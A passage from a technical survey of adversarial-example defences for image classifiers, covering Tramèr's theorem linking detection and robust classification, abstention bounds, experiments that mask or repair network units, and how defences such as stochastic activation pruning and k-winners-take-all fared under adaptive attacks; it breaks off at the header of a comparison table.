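Masking is gentler because it can leave a correct label in place. But even a mask that corrected the labels of all 950 detected attacks would cause more errors than it fixed if it turned correct labels into wrong ones on more than 1.9% of the clean pictures it acted on. Those pictures set off the alarm because their activations were unusual, so a mask that is harmless to clean pictures on average could still cause many errors on them.

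The result depends on the attack rate. If one input in 20 is an attack, true and false alarms are equally common. At one in 1,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for them to stay equal, and the stricter threshold would miss more attacks. Counting all errors equally is also crude, because an attacker picks the errors that do the most damage. Still, researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, which makes any repair look much safer than it would be in ordinary use.

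### A robust detector is also a classifier

The calculation so far assumes the 95% detection rate. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that if such a rate held against every attack within the bound, it would imply something much stronger.

The theorem treats a detector as a classifier f that can either label a picture or refuse it. The detector is robust on a picture x, with true label y, if it labels x correctly and if, for every picture within distance ε of x, it either gives the label y or refuses. Its robust risk with detection is the share of pictures on which it fails this test:

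average over (x, y) of [ max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor a refusal} ]

Here d is the distance, x̂ is the attacked picture, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Refusing a clean picture counts as an error, so a detector can't achieve a low risk by refusing everything. For a classifier g that can't refuse, the robust risk is the share of pictures for which g mislabels at least one picture within the bound, which equals one minus the robust accuracy.

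Tramèr's theorem states that a detector with a robust risk of β at distance ε can be turned into a classifier with a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier g works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the picture x̂. If the detector gives a label, g returns that label.
2. If the detector refuses, g searches all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that picture.
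3. If there is no such picture, g guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust on a picture x and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector labels x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to find a picture the detector accepts, because x itself is one and is within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different picture x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂. By the triangle inequality, x′ is then within ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label. So g returns the right label for every such x̂, and it can fail only on pictures where the detector also fails.

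Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits either 000 or 111 and noise flips some digits, the receiver can detect up to two flips, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip. If 010 arrives and at most one digit has flipped, the message must have been 000. If 110 arrives and two digits may have flipped, it could have been either message. The code can therefore detect twice as many flips as it can correct, and the same factor of two appears in the theorem.

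Like the repair that Morimoto and colleagues proposed, Tramèr's construction moves a flagged picture a short way and reads off a new label. The repair stops as soon as the label changes, which doesn't guarantee that the new label is right. Tramèr's search continues until the detector accepts the picture, and the detector's robustness then guarantees that the label is right.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector, which rejects any picture that has a differently labelled picture within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε, and the detector accepts the result although the classifier labels it wrongly. Then the classifier gives the same wrong label to every picture within ε/2 of the result, including the one halfway back to x. But that halfway picture is also within ε/2 of x, where a robust classifier would give the right label, so the classifier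 is not robust on x.

Turning a robust classifier into a detector lowers accuracy on clean pictures, because the detector rejects every clean picture on which the classifier is not robust. The leading model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, so the construction would turn it into a detector with the same robust accuracy at 16/255. Accuracy on clean pictures would fall from 93.68% to 73.71%.

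### What published detectors implied

The theorem gives researchers a way to check claims about detectors. Tramèr imagines two papers on CIFAR-10, one reporting a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 and the other a detector that labels correctly or refuses 90% of attacked pictures at 8/255. Apart from running time, the two claims are equivalent. In 2022 the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so researchers would have doubted the first claim immediately. The second might have seemed plausible, since many people assumed that detection was easier.

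To apply the check, Tramèr adds the detector's false alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's error rate on clean pictures to get an upper limit on the robust risk with detection. The detector in the table above misses 5% of attacks and has 5% false alarms, so with a classifier that gets 5% of clean pictures wrong, the robust risk is at most 15%. If those rates held for every attack within 8/255, they would imply a slow classifier with 85% robust accuracy at 4/255, well above the 2022 record.

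Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than the best one known. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 had a clean error rate of 5%, a miss rate of 19% and a false alarm rate of 20%, so its robust accuracy with detection was at least 56%. Attacks could change a picture by a straight-line distance of up to 4.0. At half that distance, the best known classifier had a robust accuracy of only 10%.

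None of the papers claimed such a breakthrough, and weak tests are the likelier explanation. Most used only fixed attacks, and some used informed attacks that were probably much weaker than the worst case. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already examined ten detection methods and found that none withstood an attacker who knew how they worked.

The check needs a false alarm rate and a miss rate at the same threshold, so Tramèr left out detectors whose papers report only an AUROC, as Speakman and colleagues do for the subset scan. The comparison figures also go out of date. Classifiers have improved since 2022, so a claim of 90% at 8/255 is probably somewhat less surprising now.

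Classifiers and detectors can be compared more reliably when their defences are certified, meaning that they come with a proof that no attack within the bound succeeds, because a weak attack can't inflate the figures. Tramèr found that the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When the bounds were doubled to 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%. With the methods of the time, allowing refusals let a system withstand twice the perturbation at about the same robust accuracy.

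### Where the theorem stops

The construction is too slow to be practical. To label one refused picture, g has to search every picture within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and for a deep network no efficient method is sure to find one. The theorem therefore leaves room for a very good detector if slow classifiers can be more robust than fast ones. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, because the limiting factor seems to be data rather than computation. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures but does less well on new ones.

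This is a judgement about current methods, and later theory leaves some room for doubt. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task, under cryptographic assumptions, on which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input provably beats any defender who fixes a model in advance. The task is artificial and allows many valid answers to one question, so the result shows that such a gain is possible, not that image classifiers would see one. The paper also cites a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues of image defences that compute after the input arrives, in which none of the defences tested did better than a fixed model under informed attack. Masking the units a scan returns would also be a defence that computes after the input arrives.

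The theorem also covers only the worst case. A detector fails on a picture if it misses a single wrongly labelled picture within the bound, even one that no real attacker would find. The theorem does not rule out a detector that catches 95% of the attacks people actually send, and such a detector may be very useful. But it does make claims about all attacks implausible when they rest only on a high score against known ones.

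The theorem also requires a true distance, which must obey the triangle inequality. Small stickers or patches break this rule, because two small patches in opposite corners add up to a change that no single small patch can cover. The theorem also doesn't apply when attackers can submit any input they like and both sides have limited computing power. For that setting, Gluch and colleagues proved that every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that works against all defenders, provided the winning side has roughly the square of the other side's computing resources. A defence here may either answer correctly or flag attacks at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs.

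In their example of an unstoppable attack, each natural input consists of a public encryption key, a bit, and the same bit in encrypted form. The correct label is the bit that was encrypted, which a classifier can read from the plain copy. The attacker submits an input whose plain bit is random and unrelated to the encrypted one. Without breaking the encryption, a defender cannot work out the label or notice that the two bits may differ. Detection and correction are therefore both infeasible for some tasks, though nothing suggests that classifying photographs is one of them.

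### What the option to abstain can add

Tramèr's measure treats refusing an attacked picture as free, and Chen and colleagues worked out what happens when it isn't. Suppose a refusal counts as an error if the perturbation is no larger than αε, for some α between 0 and 1, and is free beyond that. Take any two-class classifier and refuse every input within δε of its decision boundary. They proved that the resulting error is at most the original classifier's robust error at distance

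max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, this distance is ε/2, which is Tramèr's converse. The best choice of δ is (1 − α)/2, which gives a distance of (1 + α)ε/2. If refusals count as errors up to half the bound (α = 1/2), the classifier has to be robust at 3ε/4 instead of ε/2. If they always count as errors (α = 1), it has to be robust at the full ε, so the option to refuse adds nothing.

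Chen and colleagues start from an adversarially trained model and run PGD on each incoming picture, with perturbations of up to about 1.4/255. If the label changes, the system refuses to classify the picture. They chose this radius so that the system would refuse about 5% of the clean pictures that the model labels correctly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under attacks designed against the defence, the system either correctly labelled or refused 57.1% of the pictures, compared with 50.0% for a similar model that refused when its confidence was low. The 57.1% did not change when they counted refusals as errors for perturbations of up to a tenth of the 8/255 bound, so this system does not share CCAT's weakness. The gain is real but modest, and well within what Tramèr's check would allow.

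*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) achieved a larger gain by giving the system the whole batch of test pictures, without labels, before it answers. The system runs adversarial training on the training set and the test batch together, then refuses pictures near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it labelled correctly or refused 73.9% of the pictures, against 51.6% without refusals. The attack simulated the retraining, and Palumbo and colleagues checked that their figure stayed below the 79% that Tramèr's comparison allows. The 73.9% is not comparable with the similar figure at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, which would count refusals as errors. The system must also train a new model for every batch.

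Abstaining makes a bigger difference against some kinds of attack. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) considers an attacker who can change a network's internal features by any amount, but only in randomly chosen directions. It proves that classifiers that must always answer fail against this attacker, while one that can say "don't know" is robust. But a stricter threshold makes that classifier say "don't know" to more natural inputs as well. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) finds the same trade-off in a two-class model, where no rule for abstaining improves robustness without worsening performance on ordinary inputs.

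The number of errors also depends on how much information the system has about ordinary inputs. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, studied a program that labels or abstains on each of a stream of T inputs and is then given the true label. Most inputs are natural, but an attacker can insert others. Every wrong label counts as an error, while abstaining counts only on natural inputs. If the program is given the exact distribution of natural inputs, the number of errors need only grow with the logarithm of T. Without that distribution, the number can't be kept below the order of √T, even for a very simple set of possible labelling rules. For a million inputs, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000, leaving aside constant factors.

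The proof shows why a program makes more errors when it doesn't know the distribution of natural inputs. The attacker divides the stream into about √T blocks, each containing a different kind of input, and only one block, chosen at random, is natural. The program can't tell which. If it abstains, there is about a 1/√T chance that the input was natural and the abstention counts as an error. If it answers, the risk of a wrong label is about the same. Over T inputs, this adds up to about √T errors whatever the program does. A subset scan has a sample of background pictures, which is much better than nothing but far from exact knowledge of the distribution.

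A program can choose whether to make more wrong predictions or more wrongful abstentions, meaning abstentions on natural inputs. According to *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), some attacker can force a program that doesn't know the distribution to make at least on the order of T^α wrong predictions or T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions over T inputs, for any α between 0 and 1. With a million inputs and α = 1/4, ignoring constants, keeping wrong predictions below about 32 means abstaining on about 32,000 natural inputs.

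## Experiments that switch units off

A system that can't abstain has to recover the right label, and masking can do this only if the units it switches off cause the error. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) compared activations before and after PGD attacks in five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Successful attacks lowered the activations of units important to the true class, raised those of units important to the wrong class and hardly changed the rest. Either change could have produced the wrong label, so comparing activations isn't enough to tell which units caused it.

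An intervention study directly tests whether chosen units affect a network's answer. Researchers change those units' activations, let the rest of the network compute as usual and check whether the answer changes. They repeat this on other units as a control.

### Masking the units that an attack changes most

In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested a method similar to the masking that Speakman and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. They studied the 2,048 channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152, a photograph classifier with 152 layers. For each channel, they marked the parts of a picture where activation was unusually high for that channel, then compared the marked area in a clean picture with the area in its attacked copy. They treated the channels whose areas changed most, on average, as the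 most sensitive. They masked ten of these, all of which responded to recognisable concepts such as "lamp" or "beach", and attacked 1,000 test pictures with PGD. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

| Channels masked | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most sensitive | 75.9 | 60.1 | 51.5 | 39.7 | 33.6 |
| Ten at random | 77.0 | 40.5 | 28.7 | 18.3 | 14.3 |
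| None | 78.2 | 41.7 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 15.7 |

Masking ten channels, 0.5% of the layer, raised accuracy under attack by 18 to 21 points and lowered it by 2.3 points on clean pictures. Masking ten random channels instead made accuracy slightly worse. The choice of channels therefore mattered, and the original ten probably accounted for much of the error.

The figures are less informative about how well the mask would work as a defence. Accuracy with the mask was still falling between 50 and 100 steps, so a longer attack would probably lower it further. The attack also seems to have been mild, because the unmasked network still classified 15.7% of the pictures correctly. In *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (Suri and Evans, 2020), PGD at ε = 4/255 succeeded against an ordinary ResNet-50 99.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues also don't say whether they ran PGD on the masked network or used a fixed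 attack, reusing pictures made against the original network.

They also masked the same ten channels for every picture, which they chose using pairs of clean and attacked pictures. A defender can make such pairs in advance, but has no clean copy of an incoming picture. A fixed mask works only if different attacks disturb the same units. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, tested this with attacks aimed at ten different wrong labels. The most disturbed units were similar across these attacks in the early layers but differed a lot in the late ones. That favours masking an early layer, such as the Pool 1 layer where Speakman and colleagues found excess activity, although the mask that helped ResNet-152 was in a late layer.

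Zhang and colleagues also tested milder suppression. In VGG-16, a 14-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they found the most sensitive 10% of units, those whose activations differed most between clean and attacked pictures, and multiplied their outputs by a factor below 1. As a control, they scaled down an equal number of randomly chosen other units and averaged the results over three draws. With a factor of 0.95, the two networks did about equally well on clean pictures, and the one with its sensitive units scaled down was more robust. The advantage reversed as the factor fell. At about 0.7, the network with its sensitive units scaled down had stopped working, while the control network could still classify pictures.

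The units that an attack disturbs most therefore also contribute a lot to classifying ordinary inputs. They correspond only roughly to the units responsible for the error. Zhang and colleagues ranked units in the layer before the class scores by how much the attack changed them, and again by how much they contributed to the wrong class's score. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

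Choosing the units on which the label most depends works even less well. Suri and Evans call a unit sensitive if a small change in its output is enough to flip the label. For a unit in the last layer before the class scores, the change needed is

(score of the right class − score of another class) / (the unit's weight for the other class − its weight for the right class)

If the right class leads by 2 and the unit's weights to the two classes differ by 0.5, the unit's output has to change by 4 to flip the prediction. If the weights differ by only 0.1, it has to change by 20. Suri and Evans hoped that removing the most sensitive units would make a network more robust, but removing the top 20% lowered accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3, and no amount of pruning helped. A large difference in weights means the unit separates the two classes well, which helps the network classify clean pictures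 as much as it helps an attacker.

### Removing only the disturbance

Setting a unit to zero removes its useful activity along with the disturbance. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, tested removing only the disturbance. They studied universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on most of the pictures an attacker adds them to.

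They first worked out which filters a perturbation can disturb most. (A filter is the set of weights that produces one channel.) The change in a filter's output obeys

largest change in the output ≤ (sum of the absolute values of the weights) × (largest change in the input)

If a filter's absolute weights add up to 3 and no pixel value changes by more than 0.04, its output can't change by more than 0.12. Borkar and colleagues ranked the filters by the sum of their absolute weights, which they could compute without any attacked pictures. Then they removed the perturbation's effect from the top half of the filters in the first layer and left it in the other half. They used 1,000 photographs, one for each class in ImageNet.

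| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacked | Attacked, top half of filters restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 58% | 10% | 56% |
| GoogLeNet | 70% | 25% | 68% |
| VGG-16 | 69% | 25% | 67% |

In all three networks, restoring half the filters recovered about 96% of the lost accuracy, even though the rest of the layer stayed disturbed.

But removing the perturbation's effect from an activation in this experiment requires knowing what the activation would have been without it. A defender who knew that would also have the clean picture and could just classify it. Borkar and colleagues also report no comparison with restoring a random half of the first layer's filters. That might have recovered a good deal of the accuracy too, so it is hard to tell how much their ranking contributed.

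Borkar and colleagues' actual defence has to estimate the clean activations. They added a small repair network of four convolutional layers after each of up to six layers of the original network. Each repair network receives the activations of the most vulnerable half of the filters and outputs corrected ones, while the other half pass through unchanged. They trained only the repair networks, using both clean and perturbed pictures, so that the full network would give the right label. They mixed 25 universal perturbations to make 2,000 more, so that the repair networks would not just memorise a few patterns.

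The repair raised CaffeNet's accuracy from 10.9% to 54.2% against universal perturbations made for the undefended network, and ResNet-152's from 27.0% to 76.1%. On clean pictures, the accuracies were 56.4% and 79%. Borkar and colleagues then trained the repair on attacks against the defended network and tested it against attackers who knew about the defence. On CaffeNet, the best universal perturbation changed the predicted labels of 42% of the pictures, compared with 87% for an earlier defence that cleaned the picture itself. On ResNet-152, accuracy under another informed attack was 73.1%, about the same as the 72.7% reported for adversarial training against universal perturbations.

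This is good evidence that repairing part of a layer can work against universal perturbations. The evidence doesn't extend to ordinary adversarial examples, where the attacker can choose a new perturbation for every picture. Unlike masking, the repair can also fill in activity that the attack has removed.

### Units that react to noise

A test with radar images shows more directly what can go wrong when a defender picks units because they look abnormal. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy interference pattern that hides parts of the scene. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied SARMAE, a network that takes a quarter of a radar image and fills in the rest. They made synthetic scenes, so they knew what each one should look like without speckle. Speckle lowers the correlation between the network's output and the true scene, and they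 measured how much of the lost correlation each intervention restored.

They first found 36 units that responded more strongly to speckle than to similar patterns. Resetting these to their clean values won back −2.5% of the loss, meaning that it made the result slightly worse. They then scored each unit in the network's first block by

(clean activation − noisy activation) × (how steeply the reconstruction score rises with the activation)

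and added this up over the visible parts of the image. The score is high only if speckle changed the unit and the change affected the result. On new scenes, resetting the 64 highest-scoring units, about 2% of that layer, won back 44.1%.

How the units were chosen also mattered within the same layer. In a separate test, the 64 units with the highest scores recovered 44.7%, the 64 that speckle had changed most recovered 29.1%, and three random sets recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%. Choosing units by the size of their change therefore helped, but missed a good part of the possible gain. Whether a unit responded specifically to noise was not a useful guide, since 96.5% of the gain remained when Singh and Krishna kept the 36 speckle units at their noisy values and reset the other 64.

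Recovery also depended on giving the units the right values. It was 44.4% with clean activations from the correct scene, but −20.2% with changes of the same size taken from a different clean scene. Speckle-free activations are evidently not enough if they come from the wrong scene. Masking sets each chosen unit to zero, whatever the scene contains.

The correction worked less well without a clean image. A model trained to predict the clean values of the 64 units recovered 20.6%, compared with 47.6% for a simple filter that averages neighbouring pixels in the input. The same 64 units also did not help when the task changed from filling in the scene to classifying land cover, so a defender may have to choose units separately for each task.

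Speckle is random, whereas an adversarial attack searches for changes that alter the output. The units an attack disturbs should therefore overlap more with the harmful ones, which would fit Xu and colleagues' gain from masking the most disturbed channels. But their selection, like the 29.1% result here, relied on comparing clean and corrupted copies of the same pictures. A subset scan compares a picture with other pictures, so it can't distinguish an effect of the attack from an unusual feature of the scene.

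### Large activations that keep the answer stable

Some units are far more active than the rest on almost every input. Researchers call their outputs massive activations. A layer's output usually contains fewer than ten, and they can be thousands of times larger than the other activations. A defender who masked the largest activations would remove these first.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, tried this on three networks: ViT Tiny, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10; GPT, here a small language model trained on Shakespeare; and Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. For the language models, accuracy is how often the model correctly predicts the next piece of text, and the attack changes the numbers that represent the input text inside the model. The researchers also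 measured consistency, the share of answers that stay the same under attack, whether right or wrong, because masking lowered accuracy so much that accuracy under attack would have been hard to interpret.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency under attack | Nearby boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
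| ViT Tiny | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

Their explanation is based on the last column. A unit that turns negative sums into zero has a boundary where its sum is exactly zero. The unit is off on one side of the boundary, and its output grows with the sum on the other. These boundaries separate the network's linear regions. If many boundaries lie close to an input, a small perturbation can switch many units on or off and change how the network computes its answer.

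For a unit with weights w and bias b, the distance from an input x to its boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Suppose a unit has weights 0.6 and 0.8, no bias, and inputs of 10 and 0.3. Its sum is 6.24, and the second input would have to fall by 7.8 to switch the unit off. Masking the first input reduces the sum to 0.24, so a fall of 0.3 is enough. In the full network, one very large activation can keep many later units away from their boundaries in this way. Fahradyan and colleagues proved that a large enough activation keeps all the boundaries at any chosen distance if it dominates the other activations and every later unit gives it enough weight. Their proof covers simple networks with shortcut connections that carry activations forward unchanged. It leaves out attention and normalisation, which all three networks in the table use.

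The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't rule out a simpler one. Zeroing a huge activation is a much bigger change than zeroing a random one, so the size of the change alone may cause some of the damage. Singh and Krishna avoided this problem by comparing changes of equal size. The attacks were also very weak. In their image tests with ViT Tiny, Fahradyan and colleagues used ε = 0.0025, less than a twelfth of the RobustBench bound.

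The effect of switching off a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. Earlier work cited by Fahradyan and colleagues found that setting massive activations to zero badly damaged a language model, but setting them to their average over many inputs made almost no difference. The network seems to need a large constant in those positions, and the exact value for each input hardly matters. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) supports this reading with GPT-2, another language model. When its attention layers had separate learned constants, the massive activations disappeared and the model performed just as well.

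A defender could try the same substitution, because averages don't require a clean copy of the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) computed the averages from 100 text samples and inserted them while the models processed other texts. Fahradyan and colleagues' table doesn't include this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the averages would also preserve stability under attack.

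### Large, unusual and harmful

These experiments separate three properties of activations that are easy to confuse. An activation is large if it exceeds the activations of other units on the same input. It is unusual if it differs from the same unit's activations on other inputs. It is harmful if correcting it would make the answer right, or at least closer to right.

In an invented example, three units determine the right label's lead over the wrong one. The lead is the sum of each unit's activation times its effect, given in the last column.

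| Unit | Usual range | On the clean picture | After the attack | Effect on the lead, per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 990 to 1,010 | 1,000 | 1,000 | +0.002 |
| B | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 to 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1 |

On the clean picture, the lead is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The attack lowers it to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the label is wrong. Masking A, the largest unit, lowers the lead further, to −2.5. Masking B, the only unusual unit, changes nothing. But masking C, which is neither especially large nor unusual, raises the lead to 2 and restores the right label.

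The subset scan measures only whether activations are unusual. In principle this keeps units like A from being selected, because a value that is large on every picture gives no unusually small p-values. But on a clean picture the scan may use a loose threshold of about 0.37, and it would then select A by chance more than a third of the time. Masking the selected units would remove a value the network depends on. A strict cap on the threshold makes this rarer, and replacing activations with their averages would make it less damaging.

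### From an intervention to a defence

Restoring one unit at a time can also miss a harmful unit. Suppose the right label leads by 1.5 and an attack changes two units, each of which lowers the lead by 2. The lead is now −2.5. Restoring either unit alone raises it only to −0.5, so the label stays wrong and neither unit seems to matter in a test that counts correct labels. Restoring both corrects the label. Researchers therefore need to test groups of units, or measure scores as well as labels. This is one argument for methods that return groups, such as the subset scan.

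When an intervention works, it shows that the error on those inputs depended on the chosen units, and that the network can still reach the right answer from the remaining ones. A defender also needs rules for choosing the units and their new values that work without the clean picture or the right label. The experiments above vary widely in how far they meet this requirement. Xu and colleagues' fixed mask needs nothing from the incoming picture except its activations, whereas Borkar and colleagues' first experiment needs the perturbation itself.

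The attacker can also adapt to the mask. If the defender always masks unit C, an attacker can look for a perturbation that lowers the lead through other units. PGD does this automatically when it runs on the masked network, because the gradient passes only through units that still affect the output. Networks may have many other units that an attack could use, since Suri and Evans could remove nearly half of a network's less sensitive units with almost no effect on its accuracy or robustness. A mask that corrects most of the saved adversarial examples may therefore fail on new ones, which can only be tested by running the attack again with the mask in place.

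## Masking defences under strong attack

Researchers have tested several defences that suppress activations against strong attacks. These defences choose units by the size of their activations, with a learned mask, or by importance to a class, and none uses a subset scan. Under the strongest attacks tried, some leave the network with almost no accuracy, and the best improve on adversarial training alone by a few percentage points.

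### Keeping the largest activations

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, introduced a defence that works on an already trained network. In each layer, the network draws units at random, with replacement, and sets to zero every unit it never draws. A unit with activation h_j has probability p_j of coming up in each draw and probability q_j of surviving r draws:

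p_j = |h_j| / (sum of |h| over the layer), q_j = 1 − (1 − p_j)^r

The network then divides each surviving activation by q_j, which keeps the unit's average output unchanged. For example, with three draws, units with activations of 6, 3 and 1 have a 94%, 66% and 27% chance of surviving, and their activations become 6.4, 4.6 and 3.7 if they survive. The pruning removes mostly small activations, whereas the 2018 masking proposal targeted unusually high ones.

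The idea was that an attacker can't plan for units that switch on and off at random. On CIFAR-10, Dhillon and colleagues used an iterative attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. It lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 31.0% for the undefended network, but only from 83.3% to 76.7% for the pruned one.

These results already contained a warning sign. When Dhillon and colleagues made the adversarial examples against the undefended network and ran the pruned one on them, accuracy fell much further than under the direct attack, to 50.8%. An attacker with access to the defence should do at least as well as one who ignores it, since they can ignore it too, so the direct attack had evidently failed to find examples that existed. They attributed this to the difficulty of estimating a random network's gradient, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results.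 That is a fair description of hidden gradients.

A 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, tested a faulty copy of the defence and concluded that the pruning added no robustness. The defence averages its answers over many random passes, but the copy left this step out. To keep the copy accurate on clean pictures, they had to double the number of draws, so it pruned too little. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, corrected the copy and found that the published attack no longer worked. Even after 10,000 steps, the attack produced the attacker's chosen label less than half the time.

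Examples made against the undefended network fooled the defended one 70% of the time, the same warning sign as before. Dhillon and Carlini then used the undefended network's gradients to guide an attack on the defended one, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%. Their attacker knew the whole defence except which units it would draw. The perturbation bound was 0.031, about twice the bound used for the original 76.7% result, but a larger bound hardly explains a fall to nearly zero. They noticed the mistake only because the code for both the defence and the first attack was public.

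The k-winners-take-all defence, which Xiao, Zhong and Zheng published in 2020, also keeps large activations but uses no randomness. In each layer, the network keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, where k is a fixed share of the layer's units. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a re-examination of recent defences, the designers of k-winners-take-all claimed that it barely reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

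Under this rule, a tiny change in the picture can make the network's output jump. Suppose k is 1 and two units have activations of 2.00 and 1.99, so the network passes on 2.00 and 0. If the second activation rises to 2.01, the network passes on 0 and 2.01. The gradient reflects only the changes between jumps, so an attacker can't use it to tell that a jump is near. Xiao and colleagues intended this. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) quotes them as saying that the function "purposely invalidates" the gradient.

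The original tests of k-winners-take-all used PGD, Carlini-Wagner, a similar gradient attack, and a weak black-box attack that took no account of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tested it again, along with a dozen other published defences, and got around all of them. A longer run of PGD with a better estimate of the gradient was enough to defeat k-winners-take-all, because the defence had relied on hidden gradients.

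### Masks that learn which channels matter

Later designers tried to avoid this problem by using smooth masks that leave the gradient usable, and by building them into networks during adversarial training. Two of these methods appeared in 2021. Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), by Bai and colleagues, is based on the observation that attacked images spread activity more evenly over a layer's channels than clean ones do. CAS attaches a small extra classifier to the layer to estimate how important each channel is, then weights the channels accordingly.

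In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied the last block of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, where each of the 512 channels is weighted for or against each class. Adversarial training had brought the activations on attacked pictures closer to those on clean ones, but roughly 150 channels that counted against the right class were still much more active on attacked pictures. These channels are harmful as well as abnormal, so they are good candidates for masking.

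The network can't look up which channels count against the right class, because it doesn't know the class. CIFS (Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection) estimates this for each picture in three steps:

1. A small probe network reads the layer's activations and makes a rough prediction.
2. The gradient of the probe's two highest class scores, added together, gives each channel a relevance, g. It is positive if more activity in the channel would raise those scores.
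3. The network multiplies each channel's activations by a number that depends on g.

The version closest to masking multiplies each channel's activation by 1/(1 + e^(−10g)), where g is the channel's relevance. A channel with relevance −0.5 keeps 0.7% of its activation, and one with relevance +0.5 keeps 99.3%. The version Yan and colleagues preferred concentrates activity on a few highly relevant channels. Under PGD with 20 steps, accuracy was 46.6% for the plain network, 49.9% for the version closest to masking and 51.2% for the preferred version.

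The method uses the top two classes because the right one is usually among them, even under attack. Under the same attack, the plain network's top answer was right 46.6% of the time, and its top two included the right answer 71.7% of the time. If the mask relied on the top class alone, any picture that fooled the probe would also fool the network.

Each extra classifier also gives the attacker a new target. Bai and colleagues had tested CAS with an attack that weighted the final answer and the extra classifiers as in training. Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose the weighting and reported the worst result for the defender. When PGD ran for 100 steps against the final answer alone, the network with CAS scored 88.24%, higher than its 86.73% on clean pictures. When the attack targeted one of the extra classifiers, accuracy was 43.22%, below the plain network's 44.72%. CIFS kept 48.70%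 under the worst weighting, an apparent gain of about four points over the plain network.

Most of that gain depended on when training stopped. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit, so their robustness on new pictures peaks and then declines. The plain ResNet-18 peaked at 49.47% and ended at 44.72%, while the one with CIFS peaked at 49.76% and ended at 48.70%. Stopping each network at its peak would have reduced the gain from CIFS to 0.3 points. On a larger network, the plain version had the higher peak, 54.17% compared with 52.03%. CIFS also reduced robustness by about five points when combined with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and attacked accuracy.

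In June 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues compared several methods of this kind on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 and a bound of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of correct labels. It includes two methods, FSR and A3, that turn channels down or repair them instead of switching them off.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, change from plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
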